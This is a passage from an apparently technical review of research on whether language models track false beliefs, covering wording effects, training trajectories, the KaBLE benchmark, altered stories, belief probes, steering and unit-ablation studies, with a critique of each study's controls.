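| Parameters | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
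|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The 13-billion-parameter model's answers after "goes to get" are better evidence that it uses what the character saw than its answers after "thinks", although a test with only false-belief passages would suggest the opposite. After "thinks", it scored 94% on those passages by choosing the original place, but it also chose that place in 81% of the passages where the character had watched the move, a difference of only about 13 percentage points. After "goes to get", it scored only 54% on the false-belief passages, but the difference between the two conditions was 44 points.

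Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that scale helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones. That describes accuracy correctly, but the larger OLMo 2 models seem both to favour the original place more overall and to separate the true-belief and false-belief conditions better. After "goes to get", the gap between conditions grows from 2 points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest.

They too attribute the effect of "thinks" to how English writers use the word, but the other ending may have a bias of its own. "Sean goes to get the book from the basket" suggests that the book is in the basket, since a narrator would normally mention it if Sean were about to be disappointed. With only two endings, it is hard to say how much each contributes to the difference. The phone stories in the section on stimulus sets also end in "goes to get", so a third ending such as "The first place Lena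 looks is the" would help there too.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the activations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model directly. For each story, they used the other 11 to compute a "think vector", the average difference between activations at the end of passages with "thinks" and at the end of matching passages with "goes to get". They then added this vector while the model processed the remaining story. In passages ending in "goes to get", adding the vector raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered accuracy on true ones. Subtracting it from true-belief passages ending in "thinks" raised accuracy. However, adding it to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, which does not fit the pattern. They compared these results only with the unaltered model, not with a random baseline, so some of the changes may reflect general disruption. Still, a researcher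 who finds a direction that changes answers about beliefs should check that it isn't just a direction for "thinks".

Instruction training reduced the effect of the wording, while training for reasoning increased it. The second finding may not apply to reasoning models in normal use, because the test compares the probabilities of two fixed completions, so the model can't write out its reasoning first.

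Memorised passages are unlikely to explain these results. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's published training data and found none of the 192 passages, though the model could still have learned the general pattern from similar stories.

### Facts come before beliefs in training

A model that cannot identify where the book is is unlikely to track where Sean thinks it is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (June 2026) examines which ability appears first. OLMo 2 and Pythia suit this question because their developers published copies saved at many points during training.

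Pamela Rivière, Cameron Jones and Sean Trott kept the 192 passages and added new final sentences about plain facts. Two are completed with a place ("At the end of the story, the shovel was in the") and two with a person ("The person who moved the shovel to the van was"). The researchers call the ability to complete these sentences situation modelling.

In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, accuracy on the facts generally rose earlier than accuracy on beliefs and reached a higher level. So for part of its training, the model could correctly answer questions about where things were but not about what a character believed about them. Grammar developed even earlier: Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version scored above 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training text, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false beliefs.

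The reverse order is harder to rule out. The 13-billion-parameter model could often complete a sentence about the mistaken character's belief while failing to identify that character as the one who first put the object in place. It tended to name the person who later moved the object, even when both sentences used the verb "put". This is strange because anyone working out where Sean thinks the book is, for example, would normally rely on the fact that Sean put it in the box. The researchers suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than one unified ability.

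Their most revealing test is about the other character. Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge while David is out, and the passage ends "Marta thinks the wine is in the". She moved it herself, so the answer is always the fridge. OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage, and more strongly when David was mistaken. It seems to behave partly like the hypothetical system in the first section, which reports the earlier state whenever anybody missed a change. On the scale of L, measured in powers of two, the estimated effects were 3.19 for the word "thinks" and 1.35 for David's ignorance, so both the wording and another person's belief influenced the model's answers about Marta.

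Neither size nor a large amount of training text was enough on its own to produce above-chance accuracy. Pythia's largest model, with 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance overall, but it was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, against 5 trillion for OLMo 2 13B. The smallest OLMo 2 had plenty of text and did no better. In the 41-model comparison, by contrast, the amount of text had no significant effect. Following the same models through training measures that effect more directly, because model families differ in many other respects. Later training on example answers and human preferences mainly improved OLMo 2 13B in its hardest condition, false beliefs with "goes to get", and did not remove the effect of "thinks".

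### Beliefs stated without a story

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that measures whether models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. It tests asserted beliefs with no story around them. In the tasks most relevant here, someone states a belief, and the model has to say whether that person holds it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false.

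In the 2024 results on the *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard, models averaged 80.7% on tasks about a third person's belief and 54.4% on tasks about the user's own. The journal version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and appeared in November 2025. All of them had trouble acknowledging a user's false belief:

| Model | User's belief is true | User's belief is false |
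|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | over 90% | 14.4% |

Nobody in these questions leaves a room or misses an event, so story structure cannot explain the drop. Ignorance of the facts is not a good explanation either, since Science Media Centre Spain reports that the newest models tested were more than 90% reliable at judging whether statements were true. When a user writes "I believe that" followed by something untrue, the models seem to respond to the error even though the question was about the belief, perhaps because developers train them to correct mistakes. The better scores on questions about third persons' beliefs fit this explanation, since a model that could not represent a false belief at all should have failed those as well.

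KaBLE's low scores are therefore weaker evidence about belief tracking than they appear. Success on the third-person questions is also weak evidence, because those questions state the belief outright. The facts in KaBLE also come from general knowledge, whereas a story about Sean states where the book is. The results do rule out that models simply associate belief verbs with error, because a model that did only that would readily agree that a user believes something false.

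GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 date from 2024 and January 2025, and current models may score very differently. Evidence on GPT-5, released in August 2025, comes from a different kind of task, one without a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play repeated games against programmed opponents. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, the opponents differed in how far they reasoned about the player's expectations. GPT-5 adapted to each opponent and did better than the human participants. A player can win such a game by finding patterns in past moves, without attributing any belief. But the researchers also compared the choices with mathematical models of players who do and do not track an opponent's beliefs, and they report clear signs of tracking. The players were never asked what the opponent believed, so the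 game cannot show whether the model would keep that belief separate from the facts.

### What failures on altered stories show

Many of these precautions go back to a dispute in 2023. Michal Kosinski had reported that language models could solve false-belief tasks, and in the final version of his study GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded with small changes to the stories that should have changed the answers. One change made the popcorn bag transparent, as in the example from the first section. Models that had answered the original story correctly still predicted that Sam, who finds the bag, would believe its "chocolate" label.

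Ullman argued that researchers should start out sceptical that models can track beliefs, and that striking failures should count for more than a high average score. Shapira and colleagues applied the same approach in stress tests on a wider range of tasks. In one item, a computer engineer finds a hard drive with a misleading label, but her boss has just told her what is on the drive and asked her to ignore the label.

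Later work has made the failures look less decisive. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time to find where models went wrong. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such implications in the text removes many of the errors. This is good evidence about the cause, but stating the implications also makes the item easier, because a story which says that Sam recognises the popcorn almost states what she believes. The 2026 tests described in the first section also found that models do much better on altered stories when they write out their reasoning.

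Hu and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. One is giving the same answers as people about what others believe, and the other is reaching those answers by the same computation. In their comparison, a lookup table can give the same products as someone who knows how to multiply, but it fails on any pair of numbers it doesn't contain. Kosinski's results concern the first meaning and Ullman's alterations aim at the second, so both sets of results can be right.

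Hu and colleagues favour studying the computation, but they warn that a model can fail an altered story for reasons unrelated to beliefs. A model that doesn't connect transparency with seeing will be wrong about Sam however well it tracks beliefs. Extra sentences can also mislead. Mentioning that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents of a transparent bag suggests that she must depend on the label, because readers expect a writer to include only what matters. Hu and colleagues recommend control questions to test these other demands and a measured human score for every item. For the transparent bag, a control could ask whether Sam can see the popcorn. A wrong answer about her belief is evidence against belief tracking only if the model answers the control correctly.

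Later successes can be misleading too. Companies can train their models on failures that researchers have published, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". They compare this to adding each failed multiplication to a lookup table, which then passes the old test but still cannot multiply. They suggest using openly available models, which stay the same after release. Altered stories from 2023 are now a poor test of a new commercial model, whichever way it answers.

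Trott and colleagues discuss a more constructive approach, which the philosopher Marta Halina proposed for research on chimpanzees. An animal that tracks what others can see has to rely on observable cues, so no single experiment can distinguish it from an animal that has learned a rule about the cue being tested. Halina's approach is to vary the cue. If a chimpanzee responds in the same way to closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier, the best explanation is that it treats all of them as cases of not seeing. The 192 passages depend mainly on one cue, a character's absence from the room when someone moves an object. A model's answers would be stronger evidence of belief tracking if they also matched the beliefs of characters who were asleep, looking the other way or misinformed by a friend.

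## What probes trained on belief stories have read out

In a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2023, answered only 33% of BigToM's false-belief questions correctly. Yet the researchers could tell from its activations, with about 78% accuracy, whether a character would accept a given statement as true. Later probing work on beliefs builds on this experiment.

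### One statement with two labels

Zhu and colleagues put a short statement after each BigToM story and gave each combination two labels. In one story, a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk. The first label records whether the statement is true for an all-knowing reader, whom they call the oracle, and the second records whether it is true from Noor's perspective.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Reader's label | Noor's label |
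|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The milk pitcher contains almond milk. | True | True |
| Yes | The milk pitcher contains oat milk. | False | False |
| No | The milk pitcher contains almond milk. | True | False |
| No | The milk pitcher contains oat milk. | False | True |

The model read the story and the statement without any question, and the researchers recorded its activations at the last token. They fitted separate probes to each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. One probe predicted the reader's label and another predicted Noor's. A third predicted both at once, choosing among the four combinations in the table. These are the results for the best head in each case, averaged over 100 random divisions of the texts:

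| Label | Guessing | All stories | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Noor's | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both at once | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Many heads predicted the reader's label well. Most did no better than chance on the protagonist's label, and the exceptions were in the middle layers.

This design prevents a probe from predicting Noor's label from the story or the statement alone, because each story and each statement appears once with each label. The design controls the reader's label less well. In most of the stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the event spoils something, so the true statement says that the flowers have wilted, the coral is damaged or the oyster is empty. A probe could often guess the reader's label from the statement alone. Zhu and colleagues interpret this label as the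 model's own belief, which seems too strong.

### A probe that detects missed events

Suppose an attention head records only two things. Let m be 1 if Noor missed an event and −1 if she didn't, and let t be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The head's activations are

h = m·u + t·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. Nothing in h represents what Noor believes.

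The probe for both labels computes a weighted sum for each of the four combinations and picks the combination with the largest sum. For "Noor missed the swap and the statement is false", a suitable sum is u·h − v·h = m − t, which equals 2 when that combination is correct, −2 when the opposite combination is correct, and 0 otherwise. The other three sums work the same way, so the probe scores 100% on the original stories by detecting that a character missed an event.

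Noor's label alone is harder to predict from this head. She accepts the statement when m and t have opposite signs, and no weighted sum of m and t classifies more than three of the four cases correctly. A probe that got three right would score 100% on one kind of story and 50% on the other. Zhu and colleagues' best head scored 81% and 76%, so it probably carries some combination of the two variables. The 78% for Noor's label is therefore better evidence than the 79% for both labels, even though guessing both labels would score only 25%. The ten best heads for the protagonist's label are all in one layer, and none of them is among the ten best for both labels, so the two probes may be detecting different things.

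Even a head that combines m and t might not represent beliefs. It could be following the rule that a character who missed an event accepts false statements and rejects true ones, and that any other character does the reverse. We can calculate how this rule would score on other texts, pairing each with one true and one false statement. A probe that detected the character's belief would score 100% on all of them.

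| Texts | Score of the missed-event rule |
|---|---|
| Original stories: Noor sees the swap or misses it | 100% |
| The same stories, asking about the coworker | 50% |
| BigToM's irrelevant events: Mei notices the colourful fish or doesn't | 50% |
| Perception pairs: Lena watches one event and sleeps through the other | 50% |
| Told-afterwards stories: Lena is away for the move, or present | 50% |
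| Storyless belief items: Lena is mistaken, or Ravi is | 50% |
| Unexpected-event stories that Lena watches | 100% |

The rule fails on the coworker because he knows about the swap whether or not Noor does. It fails on the fish because missing them doesn't change what Mei should think about her oyster. In the storyless items nobody misses an event, so the rule predicts that Lena is correct even when she is mistaken. The unexpected-event stories in the last row cannot expose this rule if everyone in them sees what happens.

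BigToM already contains the coworkers and the irrelevant events, so the second and third rows need no new stories. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor the follow-up described next reports running a belief probe on these cases.

A missed-event signal is a realistic possibility. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026) reports that when a text specifies whether one character can see another, a model generates a "visibility ID" that encodes this relation. However, m could also stand for the word "not" in "does not see".

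### Twelve models and four changes to the prompt

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, 2025) extended the experiment to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They kept the BigToM stories and the two labels, but probed the residual stream (the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results) rather than individual attention heads.

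Probes recovered the reader's label easily in every model. Even in the smallest Pythia model, the probe reached 95% accuracy, although the model itself answered only 41% of two-choice questions about true beliefs correctly. In most models, probe accuracy was high from the first layers, as one would expect if the probe relied on simple features such as a statement that something has gone wrong.

The protagonist's label was harder to read out, and accuracy varied with model size. It reached about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this gap to Llama-2 having nearly seven times as much training text. Training Llama-2 to follow instructions raised the accuracy of the best layer by 20 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model, 11 in the 13-billion one and 5 in the 70-billion one. Bortoletto and colleagues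 also fit curves relating accuracy to model size, but each Llama-2 curve is based on only three models.

In the early layers, accuracy on the protagonist's label fell below 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues also got values below 50% when they reproduced the original study, and they found that Zhu and colleagues' code raises such values to 50%. They attribute the low values to overfitting, in which a probe learns accidental features of its training texts, but a probe that had learned only such features should score about 50%.

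A more likely explanation is that versions of the same story with opposite labels were in both the training and the test data, a problem noted in the section on stimulus sets. This would also fit the findings that probes scored about 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels and when they stopped the training after fewer than ten steps. If this explanation is right, the accuracies in the middle layers may be too low as well.

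The researchers then changed the prompt in four ways:

| Change | Effect on accuracy for the protagonist's label |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| A second statement, taken from another story | Lower in all models |
| "In the end" before the statement | Generally lower |
| The protagonist's initial belief, stated in the story | Higher |

Accuracy on the reader's label stayed at about 95% or above. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. The drop in accuracy with a second statement is weak evidence for this. In their printed example, the last line is "The water valve is closed", and the probe reads the activations after it. Noor's view of the milk is of little use at that position, though the model may hold the information elsewhere. The random tokens are a fairer test because the relevant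 statement still comes last. Stating the initial belief helped, even though the added sentence is the same in both versions of a story and so cannot reveal the label.

The statement in these printed prompts also differs from Zhu and colleagues'. It reads "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", where the original had only "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". With the longer wording, the protagonist's label is whether the whole sentence is true. A probe that detected true sentences of any kind would succeed, so these experiments leave open an explanation that the original did not.

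### What does a random-label control rule out?

A probe on the largest Llama-2 model has up to 16,385 adjustable numbers, far more than it has training texts, so it can match almost any labelling of those texts. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for this problem in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

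Bortoletto and colleagues adapted this by shuffling the protagonist's labels among the texts and training new probes. Accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed at chance, so they conclude that the Llama-2 probes are selective and capture structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations. The Pythia probes' accuracy on the real labels was too low to support the same claim.

The shuffled labels make this control easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's. A random label on a new text is unrelated to anything in that text, so no probe can predict it better than chance on average, whatever it memorised in training. The control would catch a mistake such as testing a probe on its own training texts, but it could hardly have shown that a probe had memorised something useful.

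Comparing against shuffled labels also can't rule out story structure, because shuffling cuts the link between the labels and everything in the texts, including the character's belief, the missed event and the word "not". The missed-event rule would score 100% on the real labels and 50% on the shuffled ones, giving it the same selectivity as a perfect belief probe, 50 percentage points.

A control for story structure has to keep the structure and change what the label means. For example, a researcher could label the phone stories by whether Lena saw Marco water the plant, then train a second probe on those labels. If that probe worked as well as the belief probe in the same layers, the belief result would show only that the model encodes what people see.

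Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes with fewer parameters. They projected the activations onto their first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A fraction of the components was generally enough to recover most of the accuracy. Memorisation is therefore a poor explanation for the probes' accuracy, but those directions could also carry a signal for absence or negation.

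### Steering with belief directions

To find out whether the models use this information, both teams also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model answers. Zhu and colleagues chose the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes and changed each head's activations x to x + ασθ. Here θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α sets the strength. Mistral's accuracy on questions about what a character believes changed as follows:

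| Direction added | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the reader" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the reader" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the protagonist's label alone did not help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the reader's label may have overwhelmed it. The most effective direction came from the probe for both labels, which could succeed if a head recorded a missed event and a false statement.

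A constant push towards the earlier state of affairs could produce the rise from 31% to 58% without improving belief tracking. Suppose a model's preference for the earlier state is −1 when the character missed the event and −5 when she saw it. It gives the current state both times, so it gets only the true-belief version right. Adding 2 to both preferences makes them 1 and −3, and now both answers are correct. The model was already sensitive to what the character saw, and the push only removed a bias. In DeepSeek-7B, the other model tested, the same kind of direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% and lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so for that model the push mostly replaced errors on false beliefs with errors on true ones.

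Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction from these belief questions to two other BigToM tasks, predicting the character's action and inferring her belief from her action. Mistral's accuracy on the false-belief versions rose from 30% to 40% on the first task and from 22% to 38% on the second, while random directions had almost no effect. With directions fitted on each task's own texts, accuracy reached 41% and 44%, so most of the effect transferred. But accuracy on the true-belief versions of the second task fell from 91% to 73%. The direction also raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions in ToMi, the older set of generated stories, from 63.8% to 71%.

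These results show transfer across tasks and templates, but all the stories involve someone who may have missed a change, so a preference for earlier states would transfer just as well. The researchers found that the words that most influenced the directions were those describing the character's desire and first action, the event, and whether she noticed it. A model would need those words both to track beliefs and to apply the missed-event rule.

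The same push barely changed scores on general exam questions and grammar judgements, which is evidence against broad disruption. But neither test includes questions about an earlier state of affairs, so questions about an outdated photograph or timetable would have been a more demanding comparison.

Bortoletto and colleagues instead used contrastive activation addition. They subtracted the average activations after wrong completions of a story from the average after right ones, and added the difference to the model's activations as it answered. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones. A preference for the earlier state cannot explain both gains, but a general direction for correct answers could, because the vector comes from comparing right completions with wrong ones. They report no comparison with a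 random vector.

Some of the other gains should be read cautiously. Several models scored exactly 44% on every task before steering and exactly 54% on most of them after the attention-head method. These scores could arise if a model always chose the same option letter and steering only changed which letter it chose. The paper also reports a separate test with BigToM's irrelevant events, but it's hard to treat this as independent evidence because the scores are identical to those for ordinary true-belief questions in all 12 models, with and without steering.

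### From single neurons to model embeddings

Massachusetts General Hospital's *Single Neurons Identified That Support Social Reasoning* reports brain recordings from 15 patients who did a false-belief task while awake during brain surgery. The activity of single neurons in the prefrontal cortex distinguished other people's beliefs from physical representations that involved no minds, and from the patients' own beliefs.

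Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, looked for a parallel in language models by using materials made for the neuron recordings. They compared the models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a text) on true-belief and false-belief trials. Most of the explanations in the section on transfer could account for a difference between these trials, including absence, wording and departure from reality. The physical trials in the human study are the more informative comparison for language models too, because a unit that responded to a mistaken person but not to an outdated physical representation would be hard to explain by missing information alone. A false sign would still be needed as a control.

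### Tests outside belief stories

No probe study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a probe on false-belief stories and then tested it, without retraining, on belief items that have no story or on surprising stories in which nobody is mistaken. The same appears to be true of studies using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. The single-sentence probes described in the section on transfer recover the colour that someone believes an object to be, so the content of a belief can be read out without a story. It is still unknown whether a probe trained on stories detects the same thing.

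Zhu and colleagues' comparison of BigToM with ToMi comes closest to such a test. They fitted new probes on ToMi and found that the heads that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86. The probe directions were only moderately similar. This could mean that the same heads handle beliefs in both sets, or that they register who saw what, which the two sets express in different words.

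## Ablating units selected by belief and non-belief contrasts

Researchers can use the belief and photograph stories from brain imaging to select units in the outputs of a language model's layers. They can then switch those units off, which they can't do with a brain scanner.

### The contrast localizer

This method, the contrast localizer, works as follows:

1. Run both sets of texts through the model and record every unit's activation for each text.
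2. Score each unit by how strongly it separates the two sets. The usual score is Welch's t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where m is the unit's average activation on a set, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of texts.
3. Select the units with the highest scores, usually the top 1%.
4. Set those units to zero while the model answers test questions, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing the same number of other units.

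A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in total, so the top 1% is about 1,311 units.

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) selected language units by comparing 240 sentences with 240 strings of invented words. Removing the top 1% of units severely damaged language ability in all ten models tested. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing random units. Without its language units, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". This does not separate language from other abilities, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that cannot understand a question will fail any task posed in words.

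They then looked for belief units, using 10 false-belief and 10 photograph stories from brain-imaging research. They tested ten instruction-trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on true-belief and false-belief questions from ToMi. In four models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy more than removing random units did. The other six showed no significant difference. Pooling the four models gives a very low p-value, but that means little if the researchers grouped these models because they showed the effect.

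### Belief units against arithmetic units

Yassine Jamaa and colleagues, including AlKhamissi, repeated the experiment on more models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They kept the 10 false-belief and 10 photograph stories and added an arithmetic contrast between 100 sums with numbers from 100 to 200 and 100 sums with numbers from 1 to 20. In people, harder problems of many kinds activate a shared set of brain regions, and the added contrast was meant to find the models' counterpart to these regions.

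Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The vision-language models took only mathematics tests with images, so the belief results come from the 11 language models. These 11 models answered false-belief questions from ToMi, from a set of longer stories called OpenToM, and from FANToM, which consists of conversations that people join and leave. The researchers compared the top 1% of units with the bottom 1% and with 15 random selections.

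Ablating the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop than ablating the controls on any test. On one mathematics test, ablating the bottom units caused a significantly larger drop than ablating the top or random units. On all three belief tests, ablating units chosen by the arithmetic contrast caused a larger drop than ablating units chosen by the belief contrast.

| Units removed | Effect on belief tests | Effect on mathematics tests |
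|---|---|---|
| Top belief units | No significant difference from random units | Not reported |
| Top arithmetic units | Larger drop than for belief units | No significant difference from random units |

These results do not show a double dissociation. Ablating the belief units impaired answers to belief questions no more than ablating random units did, and ablating the arithmetic units impaired answers that should have been unaffected. The result missing from the table could not change this conclusion, because the other three already rule out a double dissociation.

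This comparison does not show that models answer belief questions with the same units they use for hard sums, because the arithmetic contrast used ten times as many texts and could have found useful units of any kind more reliably. Selecting the top 1% always returns some units, whether or not any of them respond to beliefs. If no unit in the Llama model responded differently to the two kinds of story and activations were normally distributed, about 1,311 units would still reach a t of 2.55 by chance with 10 stories of each kind. With the same number of stories, a unit whose true average activation differed by one standard deviation would typically reach a t of only about 2.3, so noise could keep it out of the top 1%. With 100 texts of each kind, its t would be about 7.

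The bottom 1% is also a strange control. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least involved in the task, but they rank units by t, which can be negative. The units with the lowest t respond most strongly in the other direction, to photograph stories or easy sums. Units that respond equally to both conditions have a t near zero and lie in the middle of the ranking. This may be why removing the bottom units did so much harm.

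### More texts and more controls

To address the shortage of texts, Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each condition, based on items from imaging studies. Their LatentBeliefs set has two target conditions, which require reasoning about a mental state, and four controls. The examples below are shortened, but their final sentences are unchanged.

| Condition | Story | Final sentence | Answer |
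|---|---|---|---|
| False belief (target) | Tom leaves his keys in a bowl. While he is out, Mia puts them in a desk drawer. | "Tom will first look for his keys in the" | bowl |
| Desire (target) | A coach books a field and plans to use the gym only if there is lightning. No storm comes. | "The coach wanted to practice" | outdoors |
| False photograph | A bus now leaves an hour later, but the old paper schedules are still around. | "On the printed schedule, Route 9 departs" | earlier |
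| Human description | Nora wears a yellow raincoat and black boots. | "Nora's raincoat is" | yellow |
| Mechanical inference | A full glass bottle is left in a freezer overnight, and by morning there is broken glass. | "The bottle shattered because" | freezing water expanded |
| Non-human description | Penguins cannot fly, but they swim with stiff wings. | "In the water, penguins propel themselves mainly with their" | wings |

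All six conditions come from Saxe and Kanwisher's imaging study. The schedule is a stronger control than a photograph because it is wrong about the present, like a false sign.

The items are not closely matched. The bottle story begins with someone who "forgot" the bottle, so it mentions a mental state. The answer to both printed target items is a place, while the control answers are a time, a colour, a cause and a body part. If this is typical, some of the selected units may just prepare the model to name a place.

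### The minimum-statistic rule

Tsvilodub and colleagues pooled all the target conditions, pooled all the control conditions, and computed a single t for each unit. They also used a stricter rule from brain imaging, which computes t for each pairing of a target condition with a control condition and takes the lowest value as the unit's score. In LatentBeliefs, this gives 2 × 4 = 8 values of t per unit. A unit scores high only if it responds more to both false beliefs and desires than to every control.

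Suppose a unit responds to the presence of people. Its activation averages 1 on false-belief, desire and human-description items and 0 on the other three kinds, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 items of each kind, the pooled targets average 1, the pooled controls average 0.25, and t is about 8.4. The unit looks like a strong candidate for belief or desire, but only because the other three controls pull the pooled control average below the human-description average. Comparing false beliefs with human descriptions alone gives a t of about 0, so the unit fails the minimum rule.

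The published procedure may weaken this rule because it ranks units by the absolute value of their score. A unit that responded only to outdated schedules, which are a control, would have a lowest t of about −7. Unless the researchers discarded negative scores, this unit would count as a strong belief unit.

About half the units selected from LatentBeliefs were the same under both rules, and the effects of removing each rule's units did not differ credibly. Tsvilodub and colleagues also checked whether the selected units separated target from control items held out from the selection, and the pooled rule gave more repeatable results.

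### Results for 20 models

Besides LatentBeliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues built sets about communication, economic games and moral intent. They used various combinations of the four sets to make eight selections of units, then removed each selection from 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. As a control, they removed the same number of units with scores closest to zero.

Tsvilodub and colleagues wanted to know whether mental-state and pragmatic reasoning share units. For each model, they used 19 to 24 published tests on which it scored above chance without ablation. Roughly half were about mental states, including beliefs, emotions and intentions. The others were pragmatic tests, which ask what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony or an indirect request. The researchers also included two tests of general language ability, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence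 follows from another.

The table gives their estimates of how much accuracy fell, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. An interval that includes zero is consistent with no effect.

| Comparison | All eight selections | LatentBeliefs, pooled | LatentBeliefs, minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on mental-state tests | 0.25 [0.14, 0.35] | 0.34 [0.20, 0.47] | 0.26 [0.13, 0.40] |
| Extra fall compared with control units | 0.06 [0.02, 0.11] | 0.27 [0.14, 0.40] | 0.14 [0.00, 0.27] |
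| Fall on pragmatic tests | 0.30 [0.20, 0.39] | 0.39 [0.26, 0.52] | 0.36 [0.23, 0.48] |
| Extra fall compared with control units | 0.07 [0.02, 0.12] | 0.22 [0.09, 0.34] | 0.15 [0.02, 0.28] |
| Fall on language tests | 0.13 [−0.10, 0.35] | 0.20 [−0.10, 0.50] | 0.18 [−0.12, 0.47] |
| Pragmatic fall minus language fall | 0.17 [−0.07, 0.41] | 0.19 [−0.13, 0.51] | 0.18 [−0.14, 0.50] |

These figures come from a beta regression, which normally uses log odds, so they are not percentage points. On that scale, for a model with 70% accuracy, 0.25 is a loss of about 5.5 percentage points and 0.06 about 1.3.

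Removing the selected units lowered performance on both mental-state and pragmatic tests more than removing the control units did, but on average the difference was small. Mental-state performance fell by 0.25 when the selected units were removed and by about 0.19 when the control units were removed. The selections based on LatentBeliefs and the economic games account for the effect, while removing the units from the other five selections did no credibly greater damage to mental-state performance than removing their controls. For one selection based on communication, removing the control units reduced pragmatic performance more than removing the selected units did.

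Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that ablation would lower scores more on pragmatic tests than on general language tests. The estimate is in the predicted direction, but its interval includes zero, so the study does not establish the difference. The study also does not rule out damage to general language, because the interval for language extends up to 0.35, a larger drop than the average on mental-state tests. Ablating the units selected with economic games had the largest effect on mental-state tests (0.59), but it also credibly lowered language scores (0.36).

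### Entity tracking suffers as much as belief tasks

The controls in LatentBeliefs can't show whether the selected units are needed for tracking objects in general. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models an entity-tracking task with no characters or false beliefs. Its texts list the contents of several boxes, and the model has to say what is in one of them.

Removing the units selected by LatentBeliefs and the economic games lowered performance on entity tracking about as much as on mental-state and pragmatic tests. An appendix to the paper describes the effect on entity tracking as the largest for most selections. Performance on analogy tests, in which the model might match "clothing: jacket" with "bird: pigeon", fell less or showed a different pattern.

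This is strong evidence that the selected units are not belief-specific. A unit needed to remember what is in Box 3 has a role outside reasoning about minds, even if it also helps with Tom's keys. Tom's story requires keeping track of the keys, the bowl and the drawer, so removing units that record where things are would damage answers about his belief even if the model represented beliefs correctly elsewhere.

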